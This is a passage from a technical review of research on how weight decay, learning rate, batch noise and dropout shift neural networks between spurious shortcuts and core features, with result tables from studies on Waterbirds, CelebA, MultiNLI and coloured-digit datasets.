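The best-known evidence that strong regularisation helps against shortcuts comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They built Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a water bird on land. They also trained classifiers to predict hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with gender as the shortcut. Blond men appear in 1,387 of its 162,770 training pictures.

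They compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the group whose loss is currently highest. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. The standard L2 strength for their network, a ResNet-50, was 0.0001, and the strong setting was 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test pictures.

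| Dataset and penalty | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard L2 | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, standard L2 | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong L2 | 37.8% | 86.7% |

Strong L2 therefore helped group DRO and hurt ordinary training. This difference was hard to see in average test accuracy, which was between 93.5% and 97.4% in all eight cases. With ordinary training on CelebA, strong L2 raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8% while worst-group accuracy fell, as Bombari and Mondelli's result would suggest.

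Training accuracy shows how this happens. With the standard penalty, the networks fitted almost every training picture, so both training methods had little loss left to reduce. With the strong penalty, the networks could not fit every picture. Ordinary training then fitted the rare group poorly, and training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell to 35.7%, while group DRO kept it at 97.5%.

The linear model behaves similarly. At λ = 1 with 5% exceptions, the shortcut contributes 0.64 and the core feature 0.21. If the 50 exceptions are weighted to count as much in total as the other 950 examples, the shortcut contributes 0.002 and the core feature 0.50. Memorising the exceptions would add too much to the weight penalty, and ignoring them would now add too much to the loss, so the model does best by relying on the core feature.

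The result did not hold for text. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a model must classify whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a shortcut for predicting contradiction. A stronger L2 penalty either left BERT's worst-group accuracy unchanged or lowered it. But stopping group DRO early raised it from 66.4% to 77.7%.

In the 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues gave rare groups more weight in the loss instead of using group DRO. Stronger regularisation again improved worst-group error in large models, though it raised average error somewhat, and it had little effect in small ones. Making the network smaller had a similar benefit. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, compared with over 60% for networks large enough to fit all the training data. Discarding examples from the common groups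 until all groups were equal in size also worked well. A large model trained on the remaining examples, less than 5% of the data, did about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

### Learning a feature and using it

A network that classifies birds by the background may still have learned to recognise the birds themselves. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested for this by replacing the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer. They kept the other layers fixed and trained a new linear classifier on held-out pictures with equal numbers from each group. If the new classifier does well on the worst group, the fixed layers must already represent the core feature.

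| Training on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy before | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.6% | 90% |

Group DRO was almost 22 points ahead of the ordinary network before retraining, but slightly behind it afterwards. On all the datasets tested, including MultiNLI and another text dataset, specialised training methods improved on ordinary training by no more than 1 to 2 points after retraining. Most of the benefit of group DRO therefore came from giving the features better weights in the last layer.

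They then varied weight decay in a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on four image datasets. Some decay generally helped before retraining. On CelebA, no decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best setting. After retraining, the network without decay was the best. Zero decay was also competitive on the other datasets, except one of satellite images, where some decay seemed to improve the features themselves. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that strong regularisation isn't necessary for learning good features, and that decay mainly changes how the last layer uses them.

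The gain before retraining seems to conflict with the drop from 60.0% to 21.3% that Sagawa and colleagues found on Waterbirds with ordinary training. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference, because their strong setting was 10,000 times the standard one and stopped the network from fitting its training data. In the linear model, too, a weak penalty favours the core feature when there are exceptions, and a strong one favours the shortcut.

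Waterbirds is also a poor test of whether training produces good features, because researchers usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many birds. When Izmailov and colleagues retrained only the last layer of such a network on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. Training the other layers too raised it to 92.9%. On the other datasets, training on the target images improved the features more consistently. The choice of network and pretraining data mattered much more than weight decay. A larger network with more pretraining reached 97.2% on Waterbirds after ordinary training and a new last layer.

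Last-layer retraining requires someone to know the shortcut and collect examples in which it doesn't predict the label. Like any probe, retraining can't show that the original network used the core feature.

### Penalties that also weaken the core feature

A weight penalty applies regardless of which feature the designer intended the model to use. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, examined what happens when the designer specifies some of the intended features. Their models have a linear last layer with three kinds of input: core features the designer has identified (C), core features the designer has not identified (U), and shortcuts (S). The designer can protect C from the penalty, but U and S are mixed together.

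They compared L2 with three alternatives. L1 penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to set many weights to zero. EYE combines L1 and L2 to favour the identified features. Causal effect regularisation penalises features more heavily when their estimated effect on the outcome is smaller.

Hong and colleagues derive conditions under which the shortcut gets no weight when there is one feature of each kind. They assume that S = δ₁C + δ₂U exactly, with nonnegative true weights β₁ for C and β₂ for U. The table shows their conditions, simplified for positive δ₁ and applied to a shortcut with δ₁ = 0.6 and δ₂ = 0.8.

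| Penalty | Condition for removing the shortcut | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 | fails, since the sum is 1.4 |
| L2 | 2β₂δ₂ ≤ −β₁δ₁ | fails for any positive β₁ or β₂ |
| EYE | β₁(1 − k²) ≥ 2kβ₂, where k = δ₁/(δ₂ − 1) | holds if β₂ is at least 1.33 times β₁ |
| Causal effect | penalty on S far larger than on C and U | holds if the estimates are accurate |

One unit of weight on the shortcut replaces δ₁ units on C and δ₂ units on U, so using the shortcut lowers the L1 penalty whenever δ₁ + δ₂ is more than 1. This calculation includes the weight on C, which the L1 penalty in the experiments did not. L2 fails more often because spreading weight over three related features usually gives a smaller sum of squares than using two. Causal effect regularisation succeeds because its estimates already identify the shortcut.

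Rescaling every feature to the same variance doesn't generally make δ₁ and δ₂ add up to 1, although Hong and colleagues say it does and conclude that L1 works. If C and U are uncorrelated, rescaling makes the squares of δ₁ and δ₂ add up to 1, as with 0.6 and 0.8. L2 can also increase a shortcut's weight, which Hong and colleagues say is impossible. In the linear model above, the shortcut's contribution rises from 0.005 to 0.64 as λ increases. Their proof shows that L2 shrinks certain combinations of weights, but a single weight can grow while those combinations shrink.

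Their own experiments on artificial data also count against that statement. When the shortcut was correlated only with the identified features, all the penalties worked in a linear model, though not in a small neural network. When the shortcut was correlated with the unidentified features, L1, L2 and EYE made the model rely on it more, and only causal effect regularisation with accurate estimates helped.

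Results on real data were mixed. On handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in training and was reversed in testing, raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the test score by nearly 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gain depended on using core features from a model trained on unbiased data. On MultiNLI, penalties above 0.01 reduced the model's use of negation words but also made its predictions worse. On hospital records, the penalties did not reliably remove shortcuts that the researchers had constructed from the outcome.

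Weight decay weakens whatever contributes little to the fit, so it is better suited to shortcuts that appear in only a few training examples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a small pattern to between 1 and 100 training images of a single class, in datasets of 50,000 or more. With some patterns, one to three examples were enough for networks to associate the pattern with the class. At a suitable strength, weight decay weakened this association and improved accuracy on images with the pattern, with little loss on ordinary images, but it never removed the association completely. Weight decay would also weaken a rare core feature, because that feature would contribute little to the fit too.

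### The same shortcut on 4 or 196 inputs

How much weight a shortcut needs depends on how the penalty measures weight. *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2* (Ortega, November 2026) showed that whether decoupled decay or coupled L2 has the advantage can depend on how spread out the shortcut is, even when the shortcut is otherwise the same.

The networks had to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1 or a 2. They received the 196 pixels of each image and 196 additional inputs containing a shortcut, whose sign matched the label in 95% of the 3,000 training images. Ortega placed the shortcut either on four of the additional inputs, like a coloured patch in a corner, or on all 196, like a faint tint, and kept the sum of its squared values the same. To distinguish networks that relied on the shortcut from those that relied on the digit, Ortega tested them on images with the shortcut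 reversed.

The same λ has different effects with different optimisers, so Ortega compared networks at an equal training loss of 0.10, about half the loss of a model that uses only the shortcut. The table gives accuracy with the shortcut reversed, averaged over ten seeds.

| Training method | Shortcut on 4 inputs | Shortcut on 196 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with coupled L2 | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| Adam with coupled L2 | 46.4% | 50.6% |
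| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% |
| SGD with weights limited to a ball | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| SGD with weights limited to a box | 76.4% | 20.8% |

AdamW was 29.9 percentage points better than SGD with L2 on the concentrated shortcut and 22.9 points worse on the spread-out one. Every method still scored at least 93.6% with the shortcut removed from the test images, so the networks had also learned to recognise the digits.

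All of these networks were heavily regularised, which made them rely more on the shortcut. Without weight decay, networks trained with AdamW classified 96.2% of reversed images correctly for the concentrated shortcut and 95.7% for the spread-out one. With decay at λ = 20, accuracy fell to 75.0% and 31.9%, respectively. This matches the linear model with 5% exceptions, where a strong penalty shifts weight from the core feature to the shortcut.

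#### The ball and the box

Coupled L2 penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is like keeping the weights inside a ball. If the shortcut is spread over k inputs, each carries 1/√k of its strength. A weight of w on each input then gives a response of w√k and a sum of squares of kw², which is the square of the response. The same response therefore has the same L2 penalty whether k is 4 or 196. Ortega proves that, for SGD with L2, the 4-input and 196-input versions are the same problem in different coordinates. In a direct check, networks with matching starting weights gave the same prediction on every test image.

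With AdamW, the limit is closer to a separate cap on the size of each weight. Because Adam rescales gradients, a steady gradient of any size moves a weight by about the learning rate α each step, while decoupled decay shrinks it by αλ|w|. The two cancel when |w| = 1/λ, so a weight can't grow much beyond that. Xie and Li had earlier proved a version of this under conditions that Ortega's networks meet only approximately.

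If each weight can be at most B, the response to a shortcut that covers k inputs can be at most B√k, which is 2B for 4 inputs and 14B for 196. The box therefore restricts a concentrated shortcut tightly and a spread-out one hardly at all. Using the spread-out shortcut also doesn't reduce the weight available for the digit, whereas in a ball the digit and the shortcut share one limit on the total squared weight.

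To test this explanation, Ortega trained networks using plain SGD with no penalty and moved the weights back inside either a ball or a box after each step. This alone reproduced the reversal, as the last two rows of the table show. A linear model in the paper gives the same result exactly. At equal loss, accuracy on reversed inputs with a ball is 91.9% wherever the shortcut is. With a box, it is 94.3% if the shortcut is on one input and 50% if it is on four, which is as many inputs as the core feature is on.

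AdamW's advantage disappeared somewhere between 9 and 25 inputs. With SGD and L2, the average response to the shortcut was 0.084 regardless of the number of inputs. AdamW's box constraint does better than the L2 ball until around the point where it allows a larger response than that.

#### Limits of the digit experiment

The reversal held on three new selections of digits, with different step sizes, and when Ortega also trained the second layer. It was less consistent when Ortega changed the shortcut. With a shortcut twice as strong, AdamW no longer did worse on the spread-out version. With a shortcut that was right 90% or 80% of the time, the differences at the same training loss were at most 9 points, because the networks hardly needed the shortcut. When Ortega mixed the digit and shortcut inputs together, the box had no advantage over the ball, but AdamW was still 6 to 8 points better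 than SGD with L2, so something other than the box must contribute to AdamW's behaviour.

The networks had only 64 hidden units, and the shortcut had its own inputs. In a photograph, the shortcut and the object often share pixels, and each layer of a deep network changes how the information is spread out. So whether a shortcut looks concentrated or spread out to a person may not help much in predicting how AdamW treats it.

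The decay was also far stronger than usual. PyTorch's default of 0.01 limits each weight to a magnitude of 100, which few weights approach. At λ = 20, the limit is 0.05. The experiment is good evidence that the type of decay can determine which solution a network learns, but it doesn't show that switching to AdamW at ordinary settings would make much difference.

### Does decay move networks from shortcuts to structure?

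If weight decay can move a network from memorising to a general rule, it might also move one from a shortcut to the core feature, as Truong and Truong claimed in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (March 2026). Their theory uses the delay formula that Khanh and colleagues tested on modular addition. It predicts that a network stays with the shortcut when weight decay (λ) is weak, moves to the core feature after a delay when it is intermediate, and learns poorly when it is strong.

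This requires the shortcut solution to have the larger weight norm. Truong and Truong assume this in their definition, but they assume the shortcut has the smaller norm when they explain why networks find it first. Either can be true. In the linear model, a shortcut without exceptions needs less weight than the core feature, but one with 50 memorised exceptions needs far more.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They added a coloured border that matched the class in 95% of the training images, then tested the networks on images without borders.

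| λ | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 (weak) | 58% to 69% |
| 0.05 to 0.3 (intermediate) | 55% to 58% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 (strong) | 26% to 44% |

The paper describes accuracy as peaking at intermediate λ, but its own figures show accuracy no better there than at weak λ, and probably worse. At intermediate λ the weight norm rose and then fell, as the theory predicts. At weak λ the norm hardly fell. The theory predicts that those networks would keep relying on the border, but they recognised the pictures at least as well as the networks trained at intermediate λ. The predicted relation between the delay and 1/λ also did not hold.

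Other experiments in the paper are more favourable. In ResNet-18, a larger network, accuracy without borders was highest at the intermediate value of λ, with 60.0% at λ = 0.01, 69.8% at 0.1 and 49.5% at 1.0. The same was true with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using each batch's statistics, where the accuracies were 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7%. But a third version, with a different kind of normalisation, reached only 50.5% at λ = 0.1, although its norm fell by about as much as in the batch-normalised network, so a falling norm is not enough to show that a network has stopped using a shortcut.

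Weight decay gave no benefit on more realistic shortcuts. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was between 7.2% and 9.3% at every λ. On CelebA, with smiling as the label and hair colour as the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 89.1% at λ = 0.001, 88.0% at 0.1 and 87.0% at 1.0. Truong and Truong say that their theory does not predict a gain on these datasets, because total weight norm doesn't cleanly separate the two solutions there. If that is right, an engineer can't use the theory to predict the effect of λ without first measuring which solution the network has learned at different norms.

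### Shortcuts with almost no exceptions

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the reliability of the border had the strongest effect, stronger than that of λ. With λ fixed at 0.1, accuracy on images without borders was 78.2% when the border matched the class half the time, 74.8% at 80% and 58.5% at 95%. When the border always matched, accuracy fell to 10.2%, about what guessing would give with ten classes.

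*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) proves a related result for shortcuts that are very nearly always right. Each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ (the XOR rule), so neither value alone reveals it. The third value is a shortcut that usually equals the label. A two-layer network learns with plain SGD and no weight decay. It gets new examples at every step, so it cannot memorise the exceptions to the shortcut.

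The theorem applies when the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log d. As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on those where it is wrong. This happens even when the network is trained on about as much data as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

At first, the weights for both the shortcut and the XOR feature grow exponentially, but the shortcut starts with a large lead because it predicts the label by itself. Once the network is confident on nearly all examples, the gradients from those examples become very small, so the XOR feature almost stops growing.

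More exceptions can change the outcome. In simulations with a fixed and large enough share of exceptions, some neurons eventually learned XOR while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified version with a single neuron, in which XOR grows at a rate of

2q(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q)

where q is the share of exceptions. The rate is 0.28 when 5% of examples are exceptions and 0.014 when 0.1% are, about 20 times slower. At q = 0, it is zero, and training longer doesn't help.

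The proof does not include weight decay, but adding it would not supply the missing information. When a shortcut always predicts the label correctly, weight decay can only favour whichever feature needs less weight, and in the linear model that was the shortcut at every λ. In Hong and colleagues' digit experiment, the penalties that did remove reliance on a perfectly predictive colour used core features from an unbiased dataset.

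## Learning rate

A larger learning rate usually lets a network fit its training data in fewer steps, but it can lead the network to a different solution. In the two-weight linear model from the first section, the learning rate affects only the speed of training, as long as training doesn't diverge. In networks with more than one layer, large steps can prevent training from converging to some of the solutions that fit the data.

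### Solutions that large steps can't settle on

Suppose a model computes w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂, where squaring each weight stands in for a second layer. Its only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a target of 3, and the loss is half the squared error. The model can fit this example with x₁ alone (w₁² = 3), x₂ alone (w₂² = 1) or a mixture. If both weights start at 0.1 and the steps are small, w₂ grows much faster than w₁, and x₂ supplies about 98% of the output after training.

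Gradient descent with learning rate α can settle on a solution only if the curvature there, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, is below 2/α. If the curvature is h, each step multiplies a small error in the weights by 1 − αh. With α = 0.1 and h = 36, an error of 0.01 becomes −0.026 and then 0.068, so the weights move away from the solution.

In this model, the curvature at a fitting solution is 12 + 24w₂², which is 12 when the network uses only x₁ and 36 when it uses only x₂. At a learning rate of α = 0.05, the stability limit is 40, so every fitting solution is stable. At α = 0.1, the limit falls to 20, and training can settle only on solutions where x₂ supplies at most a third of the output.

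The overshooting pushes the model in that direction. Suppose the output is 0.5 too high, so the next step multiplies w₂ by 0.7 and w₁ by 0.9. For the following step to return w₂ to its original size, the output must be about 0.71 too low, which multiplies w₁ by 1.14. After both steps, w₂ is back where it was, but w₁ is 2.9% larger.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, proved a result of this kind for a two-layer convolutional network trained on squared error. Every input contained a weak feature, and most also contained a strong one. The network learned the weak feature when the steps were large enough to keep its outputs oscillating, but with small steps that feature stayed near its starting level. A simulation with 16 examples, two of them without the strong feature, showed the same difference between learning rates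 of 0.1 and 1.2. Lu and colleagues think of the weak feature as the object and the strong one as the background. The same effect would be a drawback if the designer wanted the network to learn the strong feature.

In full-batch training, where every step uses all the data, the curvature of the loss often rises to about 2/α, where α is the learning rate, and stays near that value. Researchers call this the edge of stability. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) tested which training examples benefit from it. They trained a network to tell photographs of cars from photographs of trucks, made a copy when it reached the edge, and halved the copy's learning rate. They compared the two networks at equal values of learning rate times number of steps.

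With squared error, the larger learning rate sped up progress on atypical and mislabelled pictures but slowed it on typical pictures and those near the boundary between the classes. With cross-entropy, it sped up progress only on the mislabelled pictures, because only they still had large gradients. In preliminary tests with a single seed, the larger rate sometimes improved and sometimes reduced resistance to small, deliberate changes in the image.

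If a learning rate discourages shortcuts by giving more influence to correctly labelled pictures that conflict with them, it will probably also give more influence to mislabelled pictures. Both kinds of picture have labels that differ from what the easy features predict.

### Noise and the order of learning

The gradient from a random batch differs from the gradient on the full data, so the weights move partly at random. If an engineer doubles the learning rate and halves the number of steps, the weights can travel about as far, but the variance of their random movement roughly doubles. Halving the batch size also roughly doubles this variance. But learning rate and batch size aren't interchangeable, and *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) cites stability analyses in which they play different roles.

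*Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019) gave an early explanation of why this noise matters. In this theory, noisy steps prevent a network from fitting patterns that need precise weights, so it learns other patterns first and fits those patterns only after the learning rate falls. A network that takes small steps from the start fits them almost at once. The loss on any example that contains them is then small, so the network learns little more from that example.

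Researchers tested the effect of learning rate by adding a small patch to CIFAR-10 photographs. They designed the patch, which revealed the image's class, to be easy to memorise but hard for a simple classifier to use. About 64% of the training images had both a photograph and a patch, 16% had only a patch, and 20% had only a photograph. With a small learning rate, the network learned to use the patch very quickly and reached only 70% accuracy on photographs without one, compared with around 83% for a similar network trained on the unmodified dataset. With a large learning rate, the network did not use the patch until the researchers lowered the rate at the 30th pass through the data. Adding artificial noise inside a network trained with a small learning rate also delayed its use of the patch, which suggests that noise was responsible rather than the length of the steps.

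The theory may not apply to simpler shortcuts. A network can use colour or background without precise weights, so it is not clear why this kind of noise would make the network learn them late.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that batch noise favours the core feature over a simple shortcut. They trained networks on coloured digits, where colour matched the class in 90% of the images. The gradients of individual images still grouped by colour after full-batch training, but grouped by digit after training with batches of 128. The evidence from accuracy is much weaker. Accuracy on ordinary test data was 97.10% for full-batch training and 98.06% for small batches. Colour alone would have given about 90%, so both networks had learned a lot about the digits. The theory also assumes that the network already contains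 separate parts for the shortcut and the core feature.

### Shortcuts at low and high learning rates

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested how the learning rate affects a network's reliance on shortcuts. Except in the experiments with a pretrained transformer, they mostly used SGD with a constant learning rate and no weight decay, and trained until the network got every training example right. Differences in test accuracy therefore reflect differences between solutions that all fit the training data.

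The experiments used four image datasets, each with ten classes. In Colored MNIST, the core feature is the shape of a digit and the shortcut is its colour. In Double MNIST, the shortcut is a second, brighter digit beside the one the network has to read. MNIST-CIFAR pairs a photograph, the core feature, with a digit, the shortcut. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the shortcut is the type of distortion applied to the photograph. The shortcut conflicted with the label in 2.5% of the training images in the first two datasets and 10% in the others. In the test images, the shortcut gave no information about the label.

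The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy, in per cent, across the learning rates tried. Most entries are averages over at least three seeds.

| Network | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 72.7 to 76.1 | 69.3 to 72.5 | 35.2 to 35.4 | 46.9 to 51.9 |
| Small convolutional | 88.2 to 91.5 | 84.0 to 94.6 | 24.5 to 41.7 | 43.6 to 48.5 |
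| ResNet-18 | 68.3 to 91.5 | 85.4 to 95.6 | 26.2 to 47.5 | 35.2 to 47.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.7 to 86.4 | 42.0 to 95.7 | 23.3 to 34.4 | 36.3 to 45.5 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 61.6 to 85.3 | 43.1 to 96.1 | 24.9 to 33.5 | 37.8 to 47.2 |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. The largest difference was nearly 54 percentage points, for ResNet-50 on Double MNIST. The accuracy of fully connected networks changed much less, and hardly at all on MNIST-CIFAR. That comparison covered only a tenfold range of learning rates. The fully connected networks had 25% conflicting examples on the last two datasets because they performed so poorly with 10%.

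Two artificial datasets had 10% conflicting examples. On the first, a version of the star and moon task, accuracy ranged from 74.3% to 81.2%. On the second, the network had to detect whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, and the shortcut was whether a shorter string did. Accuracy ranged from 55.3% to 85.7%. For a pretrained vision transformer on the CelebA faces, with gender as the label and hair colour as the shortcut, worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

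Most of the effect of a high learning rate can come from early training. On ordinary CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 that started at a learning rate of 0.1 and dropped to 0.001 by step 1,000 did almost as well as one that stayed at 0.1.

Barsbey and colleagues also varied other settings in a ResNet-18, including focal loss, which gives more weight to hard-to-classify examples, and sharpness-aware training, which searches for weights where small changes barely raise the loss. The table gives the best percentage accuracy for each setting.

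| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2 | 96.4 | 47.5 |
| Batch size | 90.3 | 96.6 | 46.2 |
| Momentum | 91.2 | 95.7 | 46.4 |
| L1 penalty | 90.3 | 95.9 | 46.1 |
| L2 penalty | 89.7 | 97.1 | 47.1 |
| Focal loss | 91.8 | 95.9 | 40.4 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 91.0 | 95.8 | 34.1 |
| High learning rate with L2 | 94.3 | 97.8 | 48.3 |

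At their worst values, these settings gave 68% to 73% on Colored MNIST, 85% to 88% on Double MNIST and 24% to 26% on MNIST-CIFAR. These ranges exclude the last row, which started from a high learning rate. Most of the settings could therefore produce nearly the same gain as the learning rate, and L2 did slightly better on Double MNIST. Barsbey and colleagues claim that large learning rates consistently produce networks that are accurate, rely on core features and still work after many units are removed.

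With momentum of 0.99, each gradient keeps affecting later steps, and its total effect is about 100 times what it would be without momentum, so momentum isn't really a separate alternative to a large learning rate. Sharpness-aware training is a more informative comparison. If large learning rates helped only by avoiding sharply curved solutions, sharpness-aware training should have matched them, but it was 13 points behind on MNIST-CIFAR.

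### How confident errors change the gradient

Barsbey and colleagues begin their explanation by observing that networks tend to learn a simple shortcut before the core feature, whatever the learning rate. In the theoretical analysis in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023), the network also learns the shortcut much faster at first. The shortcut's influence depends on both its strength and how often it is right. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the shortcut dominates in a linear model if its strength times (2a − 1) exceeds the strength of the core feature, where a is the share of examples on which the shortcut is right. If the shortcut is three times as strong as the core feature and right 95% of the time, the product is 2.7 times the core feature's strength, so the shortcut dominates.

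Large steps then make the weights and logits grow quickly, so the network becomes confident in the shortcut's answer on every example, including those where that answer is wrong. Suppose there are two classes, and the logit for the shortcut's answer is higher than the other logit by z. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) on an example that agrees with the shortcut and log(1 + eᶻ) on one that conflicts with it. The last two columns assume that 2.5% of examples conflict.

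| z | Loss, agreeing example | Loss, conflicting example | Conflicting share of total loss | Conflicting share of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 30% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 5.007 | 95% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 10.000 | 99.98% | 99.8% |

Here, the gradient means the absolute value of the derivative of the loss with respect to z. It never exceeds 1 for a conflicting example, so that example's share of the total gradient rises mainly because the gradients of the other 39 examples almost disappear. The effect is the same as giving conflicting examples more weight in the loss, although nobody has labelled them as conflicting.

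The table also suggests why step size matters. If the network used only the shortcut and took small steps, z would stop rising at log 39, or about 3.7, where the one conflicting example pulls z down as hard as the other 39 push it up. A large step can carry z past that point. At z = 5, the conflicting example pulls almost four times as hard as the other 39 combined, and the next large step can undo much of what the network has learned about the shortcut. Small steps cause less of this disruption, so the network can keep the shortcut while it memorises the exceptions.

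Barsbey and colleagues measured the share of the loss that came from conflicting examples during training, and found that its peak correlated strongly with test accuracy. In a ResNet-18 trained on Colored MNIST at a learning rate of 0.1, most units that responded mainly to the digit early in training still did so at the end, while units that responded mainly to colour often changed. This evidence fits the explanation but is largely correlational. They also prove that the part of the network that encodes the shortcut gets larger gradients, but the proof assumes that the part that encodes the core feature has already settled, so it doesn't explain how the network learns the core feature.

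They also checked an alternative explanation, that high learning rates leave the network about equally confident on agreeing and conflicting examples. On Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, the average losses of the two groups were closer together at low learning rates, the opposite of what that explanation predicts.

### When the shortcut has no exceptions

If no training example conflicts with the shortcut, larger outputs reduce the loss on every example. Large steps then have no confident errors to amplify, so this mechanism can't move the network to the core feature. This is an inference from the mechanism, not an experimental result, because in every dataset where Barsbey and colleagues set the share of conflicting examples, it was at least 2.5%.

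Large steps also have effects that don't depend on conflicting examples. In Li, Wei and Ma's experiment, the patch was never paired with the wrong class, yet the learning rate affected when in training the network used it. But a fifth of their images had no patch, so the network had to learn from the photographs as well.

Lu and colleagues come closer to a test. One version of their theorem uses a single training example that contains both features, and large oscillating steps still make the network learn the weak one. This is only a partial answer. The theorem guarantees that the weak feature contributes something, but not that it outweighs the strong one, so a network could still fail when the strong feature points the wrong way. It also assumes that the output stays some distance from its target throughout training. Finally, it uses squared error, whereas with cross-entropy the curvature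 from an example shrinks along with its gradient once the network is confident, which tends to relax the limit of 2/α.

A large learning rate might therefore weaken a perfectly predictive shortcut in some networks, but there is little reason to rely on large steps to do so. Even in the two-input example above, they favoured x₁ only because it was the weaker input.

### The product of learning rate and weight decay

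Under coupled L2 with SGD, and in PyTorch's AdamW, the speed of weight decay and the delay before grokking both depend on the product of the learning rate α and the weight decay coefficient λ. An experiment that varies α and keeps λ fixed therefore also changes how fast the weights decay.

Suppose two networks are trained using SGD with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01, both with a weight decay coefficient of 0.001 and for 30,000 steps. A weight that no longer helps shrinks to 5% of its size in the first network and 74% in the second. If the first network generalises better, larger steps may have moved it to a different solution, or the greater total decay may have removed a memorising circuit. Training the second network for ten times as many steps would equalise the decay.

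Raising λ to 0.01 in the second run would equalise the decay per step, but it would change the balance between decay and noise. In Li, Wei and Ma's model, each step shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − αλ and adds noise with variance α²s². The variance of the weights then settles at

αs² / (2λ − αλ²)

which is close to αs²/(2λ) when αλ is small. The speed of forgetting depends on the product of α and λ, while the size of the random movement depends on their ratio. At α = 0.1 and λ = 0.001 the ratio is 100, and at α = 0.01 and λ = 0.01 it is 1. Neither a sweep of one setting nor a sweep with a constant product isolates the effect of step size, so an experiment needs to vary both. The final solution can also depend on λ by itself, since λ sets the penalty in coupled L2.

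Barsbey and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparisons by training without weight decay. When they combined L2 with a high learning rate, they tried L2 strengths only up to 0.001, compared with 0.05 or more for L2 alone. The combination gave the best accuracy on all three datasets, so sweeping either setting with the other fixed at a poor value would have missed it.

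## Dropout

Dropout switches off random units during training, which adds a different kind of noise from large steps and small batches. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) presented it as a way to prevent overfitting. The usual explanation is that a unit can't depend on particular other units if they are often missing. In a linear model, the noise has the same effect as a penalty on the weights.

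### What dropout penalises

Suppose a model's output is the sum of the terms wᵢxᵢ, and dropout acts on the inputs. Each term is then 0 with probability p and wᵢxᵢ/(1 − p) otherwise. Its average is still wᵢxᵢ, but it now has a variance of wᵢ²xᵢ² × p/(1 − p). The average squared error equals the squared error of the average output plus the variance, and the inputs drop out independently, so the expected loss on an example with target y is

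(y − Σwᵢxᵢ)² + (p/(1 − p)) × Σwᵢ²xᵢ²

Dropout adds the second term. Its factor p/(1 − p) is 0.11 at p = 0.1, 0.25 at p = 0.2 and 1 at p = 0.5.

In the two-weight model from the first section, both inputs are 1 and the target is 2. With weights (2, 0) and p = 0.5, the output is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, so the squared error is always 4. With weights (1, 1), the output equals the target when exactly one input is kept, which happens half the time, and the average squared error is 2. Dropout therefore favours spreading weight across redundant inputs. It also reduces the total weight, since the loss is lowest with both weights at 0.67.

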